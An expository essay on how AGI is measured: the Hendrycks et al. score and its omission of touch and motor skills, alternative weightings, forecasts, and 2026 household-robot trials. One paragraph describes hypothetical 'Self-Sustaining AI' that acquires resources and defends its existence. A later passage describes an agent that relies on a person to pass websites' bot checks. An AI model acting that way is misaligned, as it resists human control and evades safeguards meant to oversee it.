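Each domain breaks down into smaller abilities worth one to six points, and the standard for earning them varies by ability. For biology, a system needs the top mark in an American exam for advanced school pupils. For pattern puzzles, it earns no points below the human median and full points only at or above the 90th percentile. For speed, it must match the average well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the tasks but not a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system using the best tests available, and two graders may reach different totals. They add that 100% represents mastery of every domain, which is more than a college degree implies.

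Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten domains equally to reward breadth and because nobody knows which abilities matter most in a machine. In people, reasoning tests strongly predict performance on other cognitive tests, and according to Kyllonen, in an OECD chapter on classifying abilities, a general factor accounts for 30–70% of the differences between people. Hendrycks and colleagues decline to assume that AI systems work this way, and they are probably right. But without that assumption, a system's scores on the ten domains give no basis for guessing how it would do on an eleventh.

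Both totals are out of date. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and its 57% describes autumn 2025, when Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. It does not measure how close AI is to AGI today. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026), which models mathematically how reliance on AI might change human reasoning, still used GPT-5's domain scores as its benchmark for machine ability in September 2026.

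### A mind and its sensors

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure "the mind rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". This distinction is reasonable, since a surgeon who develops arthritis knows as much about surgery as before, and a robot that drops cups because of a bad gripper may have planned the movement correctly.

However, the scoring applies the distinction unevenly. GPT-4 scored zero for visual and auditory processing because it could not take in or produce images or sound. This lost it twenty points, but it lost none for having no hands. Three of the ten auditory points depend on how natural and responsive a system's synthesised voice is, which is close to testing an actuator.

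Touch requires interpretation, as vision does. A mechanic who feels that a bolt has gone in crooked has drawn a conclusion from pressure and resistance, much as a radiologist draws one from a shadow on a scan. Hendrycks and colleagues could defend including vision because it tests how a system interprets a picture, not the quality of its camera, but that reasoning would also support including touch.

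Their own source theory has a place for such abilities. Versions of it differ, and the count of broad abilities has ranged from 16 to perhaps 20. In one version with 18, the ten domains draw on 13, some of them only in part. Emotional intelligence has no domain of its own, though some tasks cover parts of it, such as recognising a facial expression. Four more have no place in the score:

- tactile abilities, or making sense of what one touches
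- kinesthetic abilities, or sensing the position and movement of one's own body
- psychomotor abilities, or moving with precision, strength and coordination
- olfactory abilities, or telling smells apart and remembering them

In their limitations section, Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge leaving out kinesthetic abilities but attribute them to "alternative frameworks", such as Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, which counts the skill of a dancer or a surgeon as a form of intelligence. A reader could easily conclude that only rival theories treat physical skill as part of intelligence.

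Psychologists in the mainstream tradition have disagreed about these abilities, partly for lack of data. Cattell grouped touch and movement with vision and hearing as "provincial powers", abilities tied to one sense or to movement, unlike general capacities such as reasoning. Carroll gave psychomotor abilities a chapter in his survey, but his eight broad abilities, as *Giftedness* lists them, include neither touch nor movement. His complaint that information on tactile and kinesthetic factors "is meager" prompted Roberts and colleagues (1997), in *Charting the Cognitive Sphere*, to give people eight measures of touch and body sense alongside 27 tests of cognitive ability.

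Pallier, Roberts and Stankov (2000), in *Biological Versus Psychometric Intelligence*, gave 108 people a range of touch tasks along with standard cognitive tests. Three of the touch tasks, taken from a battery that neuropsychologists use, appeared to measure something equivalent to fluid intelligence. This suggests that a reasoning problem can be posed through touch, which supports treating such tasks as part of intelligence. It also explains why a psychologist might leave them out, since a pencil-and-paper puzzle would rank people in much the same order. The same shortcut would be risky with a system that may be very good at puzzles on paper but have no sense of touch.

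Sensory and motor abilities are now marginal in the theory. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* describes a version with 17 broad abilities, three of them unconfirmed, including touch. In practice researchers use fewer. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations*, a 2026 meta-analysis of standardised tests, also lists 17 but concentrates on nine. So when Hendrycks and colleagues set out to adapt existing human tests, they found many for vocabulary and very few for manual skills. Leaving out physical abilities has respectable precedent in psychology, but it is due in large part to which tests psychologists found convenient to build.

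### What is left of the body

Three of the hundred points involve something like bodily speed. Two are for reaction time, one for responding as soon as a signal appears and one for picking the right response when several signals are possible. The third is for moving a pointer, for example by drawing as many rough circles as possible in 30 seconds or closing every tab in a browser. The psychologists' version measures how fast a person moves, but Hendrycks and colleagues write that they "do not assume the AGI must be embodied", so a system may use a virtual mouse. GPT-5 scored zero on all three, partly because it was slow to handle images and sound.

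Other tasks test knowledge of the physical world. A system may have to choose the path a zip should follow in a picture of a suitcase, or determine whether a short animation breaks the laws of physics. Block design, which people taking an IQ test do with real blocks, becomes a question about a picture. These are fair tests of understanding, but a system can earn every point on them without handling a physical object.

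### Putting the body back into the sum

Suppose a tester adds k physical domains with the same weight as the existing ten, and a system without a body scores zero on each. If its old score was S, the new one is

S′ = 10S / (10 + k).

| Physical domains added | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | A system now at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 57% | 100% |
| 1 | 24.5% | 51.8% | 90.9% |
| 4, one for each missing ability | 19.3% | 40.7% | 71.4% |

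Adding a physical domain would lower the score of every system without a body by the same proportion, so GPT-5 would still score about twice as high as GPT-4. The omission therefore hardly matters for tracking the progress of language models. But including even one physical domain would make it impossible for any system without a body to reach the 100% threshold.

The score also depends on how the test divides abilities into domains. Psychologists used to treat storing memories and retrieving them as one broad ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had kept them together, the same GPT-5 model would have earned 2 points out of 10 for memory and 55 out of 90 overall, or 61.1%.

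The table also doesn't show that a system without a body that scores 90.9% is missing a tenth of general intelligence. A blind adult would score zero for visual processing under the existing rules and could not get above 90%, yet few people would say that such a person lacks general intelligence. The score reflects how many categories the tester included and how many the system scored zero on. Whether a category belongs in the test has to be argued separately.

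In *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), Brett Reynolds objects to the equal weights and to testing a system only once. He thinks of intelligence as a homeostatic property cluster, a term from the philosophy of science for a set of features that some mechanism keeps together. Species are the standard example, since shared ancestry and interbreeding keep an animal's typical features together. On this view, intelligence is a set of abilities plus whatever keeps them working together under strain, and an ability deserves more weight if the others depend on it.

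Until researchers can measure that dependence in machines, Reynolds proposes the weights

wᵢ = λg̃ᵢ + μs̃ᵢ, with λ + μ = 1 and λ between 0.6 and 0.9.

Here g̃ᵢ reflects how closely ability i tracks the general factor in people, and s̃ᵢ is a judgement about how many other abilities depend on ability i. Both are shares that add up to 1. Reynolds's illustrative weights give 14% to reasoning, 13% each to knowledge and mathematics, 7% to memory storage and 6% to speed. With these weights, GPT-5's domain scores produce a total of 63.9%. This is odd, because his main complaint about equal weights is that they penalize a system with no lasting memory too little, and his own example penalizes it even less.

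His criteria also conflict over how much weight touch should get. If touch tests measure much the same thing as fluid reasoning in people, as Pallier and colleagues found for three such tests, then touch should track the general factor closely and earn a large weight. But Reynolds would also like to damage one ability and see which others fail, and by that test touch would probably earn little weight. People who lose feeling in their hands can still reason, and GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics with no sense of touch. Reynolds does not propose a weight for touch, and his framework could justify either a large one or almost none.

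### Remembering for a week and working for a month

The score has no domain for long projects. The closest is long-term memory storage, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. The tester gives the system something to learn, such as a story, an invented cipher or a procedure for cleaning up a type of dataset. After the system has had 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences, the tester opens a new session, with tools such as internet search switched off, and checks what it remembers. The usual workaround for missing long-term memory is to put everything relevant into the text the model reads at each step, but Hendrycks and colleagues say this fails for tasks that need "days or weeks of accumulated context".

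Somebody replacing a company's accounting system does need such a memory, and one test in the domain comes close to what the job requires. The user tells the AI how to sign off emails to different people, and a week later the tester checks whether it does so without a reminder. This is similar to remembering in the fifth week of the job which ledger codes were chosen in the first. This test and others of remembered preferences are together worth one point.

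The domain is a weak test of long projects, though. Most of its tasks require recalling something learned earlier, which an ordinary database can do without being able to plan. No task builds on an earlier decision, so an early mistake can't cause trouble later. The tests may also be too strict. A bookkeeper with a poor memory can finish the accounting project by keeping a good logbook, and a system that keeps good notes might do the same, yet score zero if the tester takes the notes away. The zeros for GPT-4 and GPT-5 also do not show whether either could work for ten minutes or for a day, which METR's time horizons are meant to measure directly.

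Planning is worth one point, which GPT-5 earned. In the example task, a traveller wants to spend 14 days in three European cities and meet a friend in Bucharest, and the system has to find an itinerary that works with the limited flights between the cities. The task takes minutes, and the system doesn't have to revise the itinerary in response to events such as a cancelled flight.

To test memory, Reynolds would teach the system a set of items, test it on them immediately, and test it again in fresh sessions after 24, 72 and 168 hours. Each later score, divided by the original one and capped at 1, gives the share retained, and the average of these shares is the durable learning index. If the system scores 0.9 on an item at first and then 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, that item contributes (1 + 0.67 + 0.33)/3, or about 0.67. Two other indices measure whether the system's strengths and weaknesses keep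 the same pattern when conditions change, and whether it corrects its mistakes over several attempts. The overall stability index is the cube root of the product of all three, so a system scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gets about 0.55, compared with 0.67 for a simple average.

This design would detect a system whose abilities fade overnight, and the self-correction index is also relevant to long tasks. But the longest delay is one week, and Reynolds has not run the tests on any system. He predicts that improving a system's durable learning will do more to extend how far ahead it can plan than to improve its answers to one-off questions. This is a sensible guess for now, but if it proves true, memory storage would become a much better guide to performance on long projects than it is today.

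Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall with zero for memory storage and suffer from "amnesia" that severely limits its use, so they recommend reporting all ten domain scores. A perfect system without a body would score 90.9%, less than a point higher, so the total barely distinguishes a system that cannot retain what it learns from one that cannot handle objects.

### Other names for what the score leaves out

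*A Definition of AGI* ends by defining six other kinds of AI that may arrive before or after AGI. Pandemic AI could create new pathogens, and Cyberwarfare AI could attack infrastructure such as power grids. Superintelligence would greatly exceed people in nearly every domain of interest. The other three closely match the work that AGI test batteries tend to omit.

Self-Sustaining AI can operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence, which demands far more autonomy than running a shop. Recursive AI can carry out all AI research and development without human input, which involves projects lasting months. Replacement AI does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, making human labour economically obsolete. Hendrycks and colleagues write that this category "includes physical tasks, unlike AGI".

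Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score measures "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and does not directly predict automation. This is more careful than the approach of Morris and colleagues, who attached a prediction of rapid social change to a grade that ignores physical work. Hendrycks and colleagues also reject profit as a criterion, because the iPhone earned billions without being intelligent. Their presentation is weaker, because the distinction between human-level and economy-level AI takes a few sentences to explain, while "57% of the way to AGI" fits in a headline. People who read the headline may well assume that the other 43% includes physical work such as plumbing.

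Better measurement of the ten domains would not add physical abilities to the score. Reynolds notes that a system could score 95% under his revised weights, with a stability index of 0.9, and still lack motor control, a sense of touch and the ability to find its way around a real place. He regards this omission as a choice of scope and thinks physical abilities need a separate assessment.

The score also leaves out specialist work. Hendrycks and colleagues set their standard at what well-educated people commonly know and can do, and deliberately exclude the expertise that employers pay for. A system that scores 100% might therefore be unable to wire a house because it has no hands, or to draft a complicated tax appeal because it lacks the training, even though the appeal requires only reading, thinking and writing.

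## Tests that require a body

Some proposed tests for human-level AI require the machine to perform tasks in a house or a workplace. Most are older and much looser than the DeepMind schemes, with no fixed items and hardly any scoring rules.

### What would count as passing

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested a test in which a machine walks into an ordinary American home it has never seen and makes a cup of coffee. It would have to find the kitchen, the coffee machine, the coffee and a mug, and work out what the buttons do. Nearly any adult could do this. The test is hard for machines because the house is unfamiliar; vending machines have made coffee for decades, but in places that engineers arranged for them. However, the test covers only one task. A company could record coffee-making in ten thousand kitchens and use the recordings to train a robot that succeeds in nearly all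 of them but can do nothing else. On DeepMind's 2023 grid, that robot would be a narrow AI.

Marcus's 2022 task of cooking in an arbitrary kitchen explicitly extends Wozniak's task of making coffee. He didn't specify how many kitchens or how good the food must be, but cooking is far broader than making coffee, since a cook has to cope with whatever is in the fridge, an unfamiliar stove and several pans at once. *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, the open letter that contains the task, argues that a household robot needs far more general intelligence than a self-driving car. Roads are much the same from town to town, while every home is different and has its own hazards.

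Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, proposed in 2005 to replace Turing's test with an "employment test", which a system passes if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. Progress toward passing is the fraction of those jobs that the system can do acceptably. This handles the lack of a body better than a pass mark does, because a system without one gets credit for bookkeeping but not for roofing, and the shortfall shows how much paid work it still can't do. The fraction depends on whether the tester counts occupations or workers. In a country with a million drivers and a few hundred actuaries, the two occupations have equal weight on a list of job titles, but drivers have far more weight in a headcount. Neither method counts the unpaid care that families provide.

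Ben Goertzel, whose 2007 book helped to popularise the term AGI, proposed a "robot student" test, in which a machine would enrol at a university, take the same classes as people and earn a degree. Despite the name, the test requires a body only for some courses, such as nursing, where students have to lift patients. A student can complete a history degree by distance learning with a keyboard. Every degree takes years, and later courses build on earlier ones, so the test includes a long project even when it includes no physical work.

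### Marcus drops the kitchen

Marcus wrote his letter after Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2029. He listed five things he expected AI still to be unable to do that year, starting with those most people find easiest and ending with those that need expertise. Cooking came third, after following a film and following a novel, and before writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. He offered Musk a $100,000 bet. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) reported in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* that other backers had raised the stake and that Musk had not replied.

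Musk would have won the bet Gary Marcus offered him if AI managed any three of its five tasks. Marcus later clarified that one system had to manage all three. A language model could therefore have passed without cooking, by following films, understanding novels and writing the required code.

In late 2024 Marcus made a similar bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. This list had ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them. Four of the 2022 tasks reappear, namely the film, the novel, the code and the proofs. The other six are

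- writing short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- learning the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- writing screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize

The kitchen task is the only one of the original five missing from the list of ten, and none of the ten requires a body. The Nobel-level discovery comes closest, because many such discoveries have needed laboratory work, but a theoretical discovery would also count. Marcus may have wanted to keep the bet fair, since he could easily have won a point by betting against a robot cook within three years. Still, the omission matters to anyone who cites him to support the view that AGI needs a body. A system without one could score four out of five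 on his first list and ten out of ten on his second.

### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has one question on when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear and another on when the first "general" one will. Only the general system has to control a robot. The prediction market Manifold has a copy of the general question that reproduces its criteria in full.

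| | Weakly general | General |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A text-only Turing test, of the standard once set for the silver Loebner Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to unmask the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to | At least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a question set by Hendrycks and colleagues |
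| Exam or code | The 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam | 90% of interview-level programming problems, on the first answer |
| Action | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

At the end of October 2025, the median Metaculus forecast was 17 October 2027 for the weakly general system, a question opened by Anthony (2020), and June 2033 for the general system, whose question involves a robot. By late October 2026, the medians were 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030. The first had moved about six weeks earlier and the second about two and a half years earlier, which narrowed the gap between them to three years and two months. Some weeks later, the median for the general system had moved to 15 April 2030.

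The questions differ in every row of the table, so the gap can't be treated as simply the time that a body adds. The knowledge and programming tests are old and probably no longer cause any delay. The conversation test might, because a judge can often expose a chatbot by asking for something its developer has trained it to refuse, and companies have little reason to build a model that hides what it is. Some of the three years therefore comes from the conversation test, which makes the gap closer to an upper limit on the delay from the robot.

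The robot task is also easier than Wozniak's or Marcus's because it requires only one demonstration, which need not take place in a stranger's house. The question can resolve on a credible statement from the developer. A laboratory could therefore meet this criterion years before it had a robot that people would trust to work unsupervised in a kitchen.

Another survey suggests that a stricter standard for desk work can move a forecast much further than adding a robotics requirement does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) polled a panel of AI experts in April and May, using a definition of AGI that left out physical work. The system had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.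 The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100, and put the median year, if it happened, at 2050. That is about twenty years later than the Metaculus date for a system that can assemble the Ferrari. The two dates aren't strictly comparable, because the forecasts came from different people months apart and a majority vote is a demanding condition.

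### Whether intelligence needs a body

Whether the test should include the robot depends partly on an old dispute about whether anything can be intelligent without sensing and acting in the world. Forecasts cannot settle whether the robot should be included.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, gave the best-known argument that intelligence needs a body. In the 1980s he built insect-like robots that avoided obstacles and explored rooms using simple behaviours that ran in parallel, with no central model of the room. He pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that move and perceive well, and only a short time after that to produce language and expert knowledge. He concluded that reasoning must be fairly simple once an agent can sense and act. Murray Shanahan, whose broad definition of AGI Morris and colleagues considered, made a related case in a 2010 book. He argued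 that thinking is largely an inner rehearsal of interactions with the world, so a mind needs experience of such interactions.

Later events have supported only half of Brooks's argument. Clearing a table has proved harder for machines than passing exams, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. But language models learned to reason without first learning to move, so these abilities don't have to develop in the order they evolved.

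*Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a survey, claims that a system with a body necessarily has agency, meaning that it performs intentional actions that it wants to perform. This is hard to believe of a robot vacuum cleaner, which has a body and steers around chair legs. *Embodied Intelligence* (2025) makes the more modest claim that embodied AI is a key step toward AGI, which doesn't make having a body part of the definition of AGI.

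*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, including grounding, the connection between symbols and the things they stand for. Part of the evidence for this requirement is an anthropological theory that people build even abstract concepts out of bodily experience. Bakshi admits that human intelligence is a sample of one, and tries to separate what any general intelligence would need from what people merely happen to have. But evidence about how people form concepts is weak support for a requirement on machines, which may form them differently.

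Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, accept that requirement but deny that meeting it takes a body. Grounding, as they define it, gives symbols a consistent meaning by tying them to something outside the symbols. Embodiment is spatial presence in the physical world. An agent senses and acts in a continuous loop, but the environment may be entirely digital. They extract four properties from five established definitions of intelligence, and treat any agent that has all four as intelligent. They then ask what each property needs:

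- **Motivation** means preferring some states of the world to others. Symbols alone contain no such ranking, so it has to come from outside, which requires grounding.
- **Prediction** doesn't even require grounding, since language models predict text well from statistical patterns.
- **Understanding causes** requires acting and observing what changes, in an environment with consistent rules. The environment can be software.
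- **Learning from experience** requires a way to value outcomes and a way to improve on them. Programs that taught themselves chess and Go had both.

Ma and Narayanan conclude that intelligence needs grounding but not a body, because three of the four properties of intelligence they consider need grounding and none needs a body. Their example is a language model on a server that has to earn a set amount of money online in a fixed time. It sells code fixes and small programs, compares what each brings in, and does more of what pays. A cooperative person transfers money for it and passes the checks that websites use to keep out bots, but every idea has to come from the model.

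They concede that AI will probably first become intelligent through embodiment, because a rich and consistent digital world is hard to build. They also concede that a system could in theory learn physical intuition from images and sound, but so inefficiently that having a body may be the only practical way, and that their conclusion depends on their definitions.

The argument shows that something without a body could be intelligent, but it does much less to show that such a system would be as general as people are. Asked about physical intuition, Ma and Narayanan reply that intelligence is mastery of one's own environment, so an agent that operates on the internet doesn't need any. By that standard, a Go program has mastered its environment too, and nobody calls it AGI. One of the definitions they rely on measures the ability to achieve goals in "a wide range of environments", and if that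 range includes kitchens, physical intuition becomes necessary again. Their money-making agent can also use a person's hands and identity when a website requires a human. If it could direct the same person around a kitchen, it might get dinner made, but most people would say that the person had cooked it.

### The same robot for a person and an AI

One objection to the coffee and kitchen tests is that a capable mind could fail them because its robot body has poor hands. *Physical AI*, a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), describes a similar problem. Researchers on a project called AdaPT taught a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, to serve at tennis. The robot could not keep its balance through a professional-style serve with its heavier hand, so they fitted a light gripper for those serves and used the heavier hand only for simpler ones. Anyone who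 judged the control software by the professional-style serves with the heavier hand would have blamed it for a problem caused by the hand's weight.

The criteria for the Metaculus question deal with this by supposing that the system has "appropriate actuators", which leaves the developer to find suitable hands. A more informative repair is to let a person operate the same robot by remote control and compare the two. Suppose a person clears a table properly in a share b of attempts with their own hands, and in a share h through the robot, and the AI manages a share a through the same robot. Then

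a/b = (a/h) × (h/b).

The ratio a/h compares the AI with a person operating the same robot, and h/b compares that person's success rate through the robot with their success rate by hand. If the person succeeds 95 times out of 100 by hand and 60 times through the robot, and the AI succeeds 45 times, then a/h is 0.75 and h/b is about 0.63. The AI succeeds less than half as often as the person does by hand, and most of that gap comes from the robot.

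The equipment for such a comparison already exists. In HOMIE, another G1 project described in *Physical AI*, an operator wears a frame that copies the position of their arms to the robot, controls its hands with gloves, and uses pedals to make it walk, turn and change height. A separate learned controller keeps the robot balanced. The researchers recorded 50 demonstrations of each task and trained an AI system to issue the arm, hand and height commands instead of the operator, with the same kind of balance control. The AI succeeded in 11 of 15 attempts to squat and pick a tomato off a low sofa, and in 12 of 15 attempts to pick up an object from a table and put it elsewhere.

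The monograph gives no success rate for the operator on either task, so a is known and h is not. Fifteen attempts are also too few to distinguish a system from a rather clumsy operator or a very good one. A system that succeeds 11 times out of 15 could have a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 92%.

A proper comparison would answer the objection about hands, but it would have other weaknesses. The HOMIE operator feels no force from the robot's hands and can only tell a firm grip from a crushing one by looking. An AI that reads the robot's joint sensors directly might beat the operator for that reason alone. A first-time operator would also set a very different standard from one with a year's experience. And if the robot is so poor that even a skilled operator almost never succeeds, the test can't separate good controllers from bad ones.

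A good result also doesn't mean that the robot is useful. A system that matches its operator, with a/h at 1, has shown skill in controlling a body, and Hendrycks and colleagues could reasonably give it full marks because they wanted to measure the mind separately from its actuators. But a café owner cares about a/b, because a robot that drops a third of the cups is no use in the café, even if it would drop as many with a human operator.

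### Grading robots

An all-purpose household robot fits neither column of Morris and colleagues' grid, but robotics researchers have drawn up scales that include it. In *Toward Embodied AGI*, Wang and Sun (2025) define embodied AGI as a system with human-like interaction that can do varied, open-ended tasks in the real world as well as people can. They propose five levels, modeled on those for driving automation.

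| Level | What the robot can do | Equivalent in driving |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | One task, such as grasping, including in places it has not seen | Keeping to a speed or a lane |
| L2 | Multi-step tasks that it breaks down itself, within a fixed set of skills | Parking |
| L3 | Many kinds of task, with adjustments on the way, but unreliably if the task is new | Long motorway journeys with a person watching |
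| L4 | A broad range of tasks it has not seen | Most driving, with a little human help |
| L5 | Whatever people need day to day | All driving, with no human help |

In May 2025 Wang and Sun placed the best robots between L1 and L2. Some could grasp objects in changing light and against new backgrounds but could not apply that skill to a different kind of task. The coffee test would fall around L2 or L3 because it has several steps but only one purpose. The competent cook is nearer L4.

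The levels also depend on abilities that have little to do with handling objects. L5 requires self-awareness and an understanding of social relationships, so a robot that could do every chore in any house but had no sense of itself would stay at L4. *From Screens to Scenes* (2025), a survey of embodied AI in healthcare, has another five-level scheme, which covers perception, learning, generalisation to new tasks and interaction with people. A system can be at different levels on each. The survey warns against pursuing the higher levels indiscriminately, which is sensible advice for a hospital, where a machine that does one job safely may be worth more than one that attempts everything.

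The Shanghai team define physical AGI as a system that can solve unfamiliar real-world problems in many domains about as well as capable people, and they describe progress toward it along four dimensions rather than in levels. Breadth is the range of physical conditions in which the system works. They distinguish this from the number of named tasks it can do, because many differently named tasks use the same grasp. Depth is how well and how reliably it works within that range. Plasticity is how efficiently it can learn something new when its existing skills fall short, and any demonstrations or adjustments that people supply count against its efficiency. Continuity is how much of what it learns it keeps.

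*Physical AI* distinguishes three types of robot: one that applies skills it already has, one that solves a new difficulty but forgets the solution, and one that solves it and remembers the solution. A robot that passes Wozniak's test by making coffee in a stranger's kitchen at the first attempt could be any of the three, because a kitchen that is new to the tester may be much like hundreds in the robot's training data. To find out which type it is, the tester would have to choose a kitchen in which the robot fails, record how much help it needs before it succeeds, and return some weeks later to a similar kitchen.

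## What robots can do in places they have not seen

In 2026 two American robotics companies published results from tests in homes and on equipment their robots had not seen before. The robots finished some ordinary chores about half the time, after training for those chores elsewhere. An adult asked to make a stranger's bed would almost never fail. A tester who can choose physical tasks could therefore still deny any system the label AGI under DeepMind's 2023 scheme.

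### From a camera image to a movement

The robots run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) gives the general form as

p(Aₜ | oₜ), with Aₜ = [aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊ₘ].

Here oₜ is the robot's input at time t, which consists of pictures from one or more cameras, the instruction, and the current positions of its joints and hands. The model assigns probabilities to possible sequences of movements Aₜ for the next moment or so. Suppose the instruction is to put a towel in a basket. The picture shows the towel to the left of an open hand, and the model produces a short sequence of joint movements that bring the hand closer to the towel. The robot carries them out, takes new pictures, and repeats the process. If the hand misses, the next picture shows the towel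 still on the floor, so the robot can try again without a rule for missed towels.

A large network is too slow to steer a robot's hand directly, so the humanoid-robot maker Figure split the work between two parts. *Helix* describes a slow part that interprets the scene and the instruction, and a fast part that turns that interpretation into movement commands 200 times a second. In the version described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the fast part takes input from cameras in the head and palms, touch sensors in the fingertips and the position of the whole body, and it controls everything from the legs to individual fingers. Touch is one of its regular inputs, although Hendrycks and colleagues left it out of their AGI score.

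### Why robots have less to learn from

Language models learn from text that people had already written for other reasons, but there is no comparable record of how hands move. Robots usually learn from demonstrations instead, in which a person steers the robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the matching joint movements. Each hour of this data takes an hour of skilled work on an expensive machine. The data also comes from different robots, tasks and places, as the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 points out in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). A company that gets good results on one task therefore can't easily tell whether ten times as much data would improve the others.

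Video of people doing chores is cheaper, but it doesn't show how hard their hands squeeze. Figure decided to spend a billion dollars over a year paying people to film themselves doing jobs such as folding laundry, according to Koetsier's *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore* (2026). The resulting dataset, Index, grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. About 2,100 people filming without a break would produce recordings at the same rate.

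The other company, Physical Intelligence, makes models that control many kinds of robot. It trains them on demonstrations from different robots, human video, and recordings of robots working by themselves. The company's *π0.7* (2026) describes labeling each recording for quality and speed, so that the model can learn from poor attempts as well as good ones without copying the poor ones.

### Thirty rented homes

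In September 2026 Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robots to work there "without any new training". However, 腾讯科技 explains that the model, Helix 2.5, had trained on all three of the test's tasks in other places. The homes and the beds, towels and toys in them were new to it.

| Task | What counted as success | Successes in 140 trials | Rate |
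|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Pillows and duvet pulled up to the top third of the bed, and the covers flat | 94 | 67% |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 87 | 62% |
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 | 40% |

Overall, the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. 极客公园 reports that a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety or if time ran out. Trials received no partial credit, and Figure used the same version of the model in every home. A model with the same task training that had not first learned from Index succeeded about 9% of the time.

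These rules make the test much more informative than a video. But Figure ran the test itself, in homes it chose, and 极客公园's reporter thought they looked like 30 well-lit show homes. The number of trials also makes the result look more certain than it is, because there were an average of 14 per home, and a robot that gets stuck beside a bed in a cramped room will probably get stuck there again.

The robots were sometimes slow. In the company's videos, folding four towels took more than five minutes, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). A person would probably need a minute or two. Tidying a room took about a minute and a half, with a person handing the robot the basket. On the last toy, the robot missed its first grasp, changed its angle and tried again.

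Tony Zhao, a co-founder of the competing household-robot company Sunday Robotics, replied that useful work needs reliability as well as the ability to cope with new places. Sunday's own robot had folded laundry successfully in 778 of 785 attempts, or 99.1%. Each attempt involved one garment, whereas Figure's robot had to fold four towels and put them all in a basket. If the robot's success on each towel was independent of the others, a 62% success rate for four implies about 89% for each, since 0.89⁴ is about 0.62. Figure's robot would then fail on about one towel in nine, compared with one garment in 112 for Sunday's. The basket or the time limit may have caused some of Figure's failures, but they could hardly explain a gap that wide.

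Nikolai Ensslen, who develops humanoid robots, went further and said the numbers prove that robots trained by imitation cannot generalise. He takes generalising to mean succeeding every time in a new place. That is an odd definition, because it does not distinguish a 9% success rate from a 56% one. A household could still reasonably want a robot that succeeds every time. If the robot did all three chores one after another, and the outcomes were independent, it would finish them without a failure about one day in six.

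### An unfamiliar appliance and an unfamiliar robot

Physical Intelligence gave its π0.7 model a harder test than working in a new home by asking it to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. After a few false starts, the robot completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. After several such sessions, the company used the spoken instructions to train the part of the system that chooses each step, and the robot could then work through the task without coaching. This comes close to the test of learning that *Physical AI* calls for, but Physical Intelligence published the attempts as videos, without a success rate.

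Researchers taught a model to fold laundry on a small two-armed robot, then had it control a pair of heavy industrial arms for which they had no folding data. The Decoder reports that the arms folded T-shirts successfully 80% of the time. The people who had recorded the original demonstrations, who averaged 375 hours of remote-control experience, did about as well when they tried the heavy arms for the first time.

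The ratio a/h, which compares the AI with a person on the same robot, was therefore about 1. This is strong evidence that the model controls a robot as well as a skilled person who is new to it, but it doesn't show how the model compares with someone who has used those arms for months. The arms are heavy and their grippers imprecise, which probably lowered the human score. A person folding by hand would hardly ever fail, so a/b, the figure that matters to a laundry, was probably not much above 0.8.

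### Robots at work, with people on call

Some robots already do paid work. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that an earlier Physical Intelligence model ran a laundry robot at a dry cleaner's without human help 92% of the time. Another robot packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse, though that is hard to judge without an experienced packer's rate. On a page published by Physical Intelligence, one of the company's partners wrote that better models mean "less fatigue for our remote intervention team".

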